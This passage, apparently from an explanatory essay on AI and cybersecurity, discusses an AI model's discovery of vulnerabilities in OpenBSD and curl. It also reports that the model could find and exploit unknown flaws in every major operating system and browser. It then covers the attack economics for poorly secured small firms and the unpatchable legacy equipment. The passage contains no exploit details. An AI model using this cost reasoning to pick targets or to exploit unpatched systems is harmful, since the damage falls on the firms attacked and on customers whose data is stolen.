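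Some signs suggest that severe vulnerabilities become rare before minor ones do. In OpenBSD, the most critical vulnerability Mythos Preview found would let an attacker crash a machine but not take control of it. Anthropic's scanner rated nearly all of its November findings in curl as low-severity. But curl had a record number of vulnerabilities waiting for a release in October, so people were still finding many. OpenBSD and curl are unusually well examined, and Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

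### Large firms, small firms and old equipment

Murphy and Stone divide organisations into "leading-edge" ones, which have strong security teams and can use new tools quickly, and "trailing-edge" ones, which rely on old software and have few security staff. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

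Neglecting security was often a reasonable gamble because skilled attackers had better targets, as Ptacek pointed out about neglected devices. Suppose a break-in at a small firm earns an attacker $5,000 on average but takes $20,000 of expert labour, so nobody attacks. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the firm becomes a profitable target without having changed anything.

Murphy and Stone expect many of these companies to invest only after an attack. If many were attacked at once, they would compete for the same few specialists, and modernising their systems could take years. Equifax had already spent two years on such a plan when attackers broke in. Customers whose data attackers stole would also bear some of the harm, which gives companies less reason to spend money on preventing it.

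A small organisation that uses mostly online services from a large provider gets that provider's patches without doing anything. It may be safer than a bigger company that runs its own old software, because AI tools have to be fitted to each company's network, which costs money.

Old equipment has the worst prospects. After Heartbleed, people who ran ordinary web servers could patch quickly, but owners of industrial control systems containing the same code had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, they never got a patch. A machine that can no longer be patched keeps the same vulnerabilities until somebody replaces it, and attackers can find and exploit more of them as their models improve.
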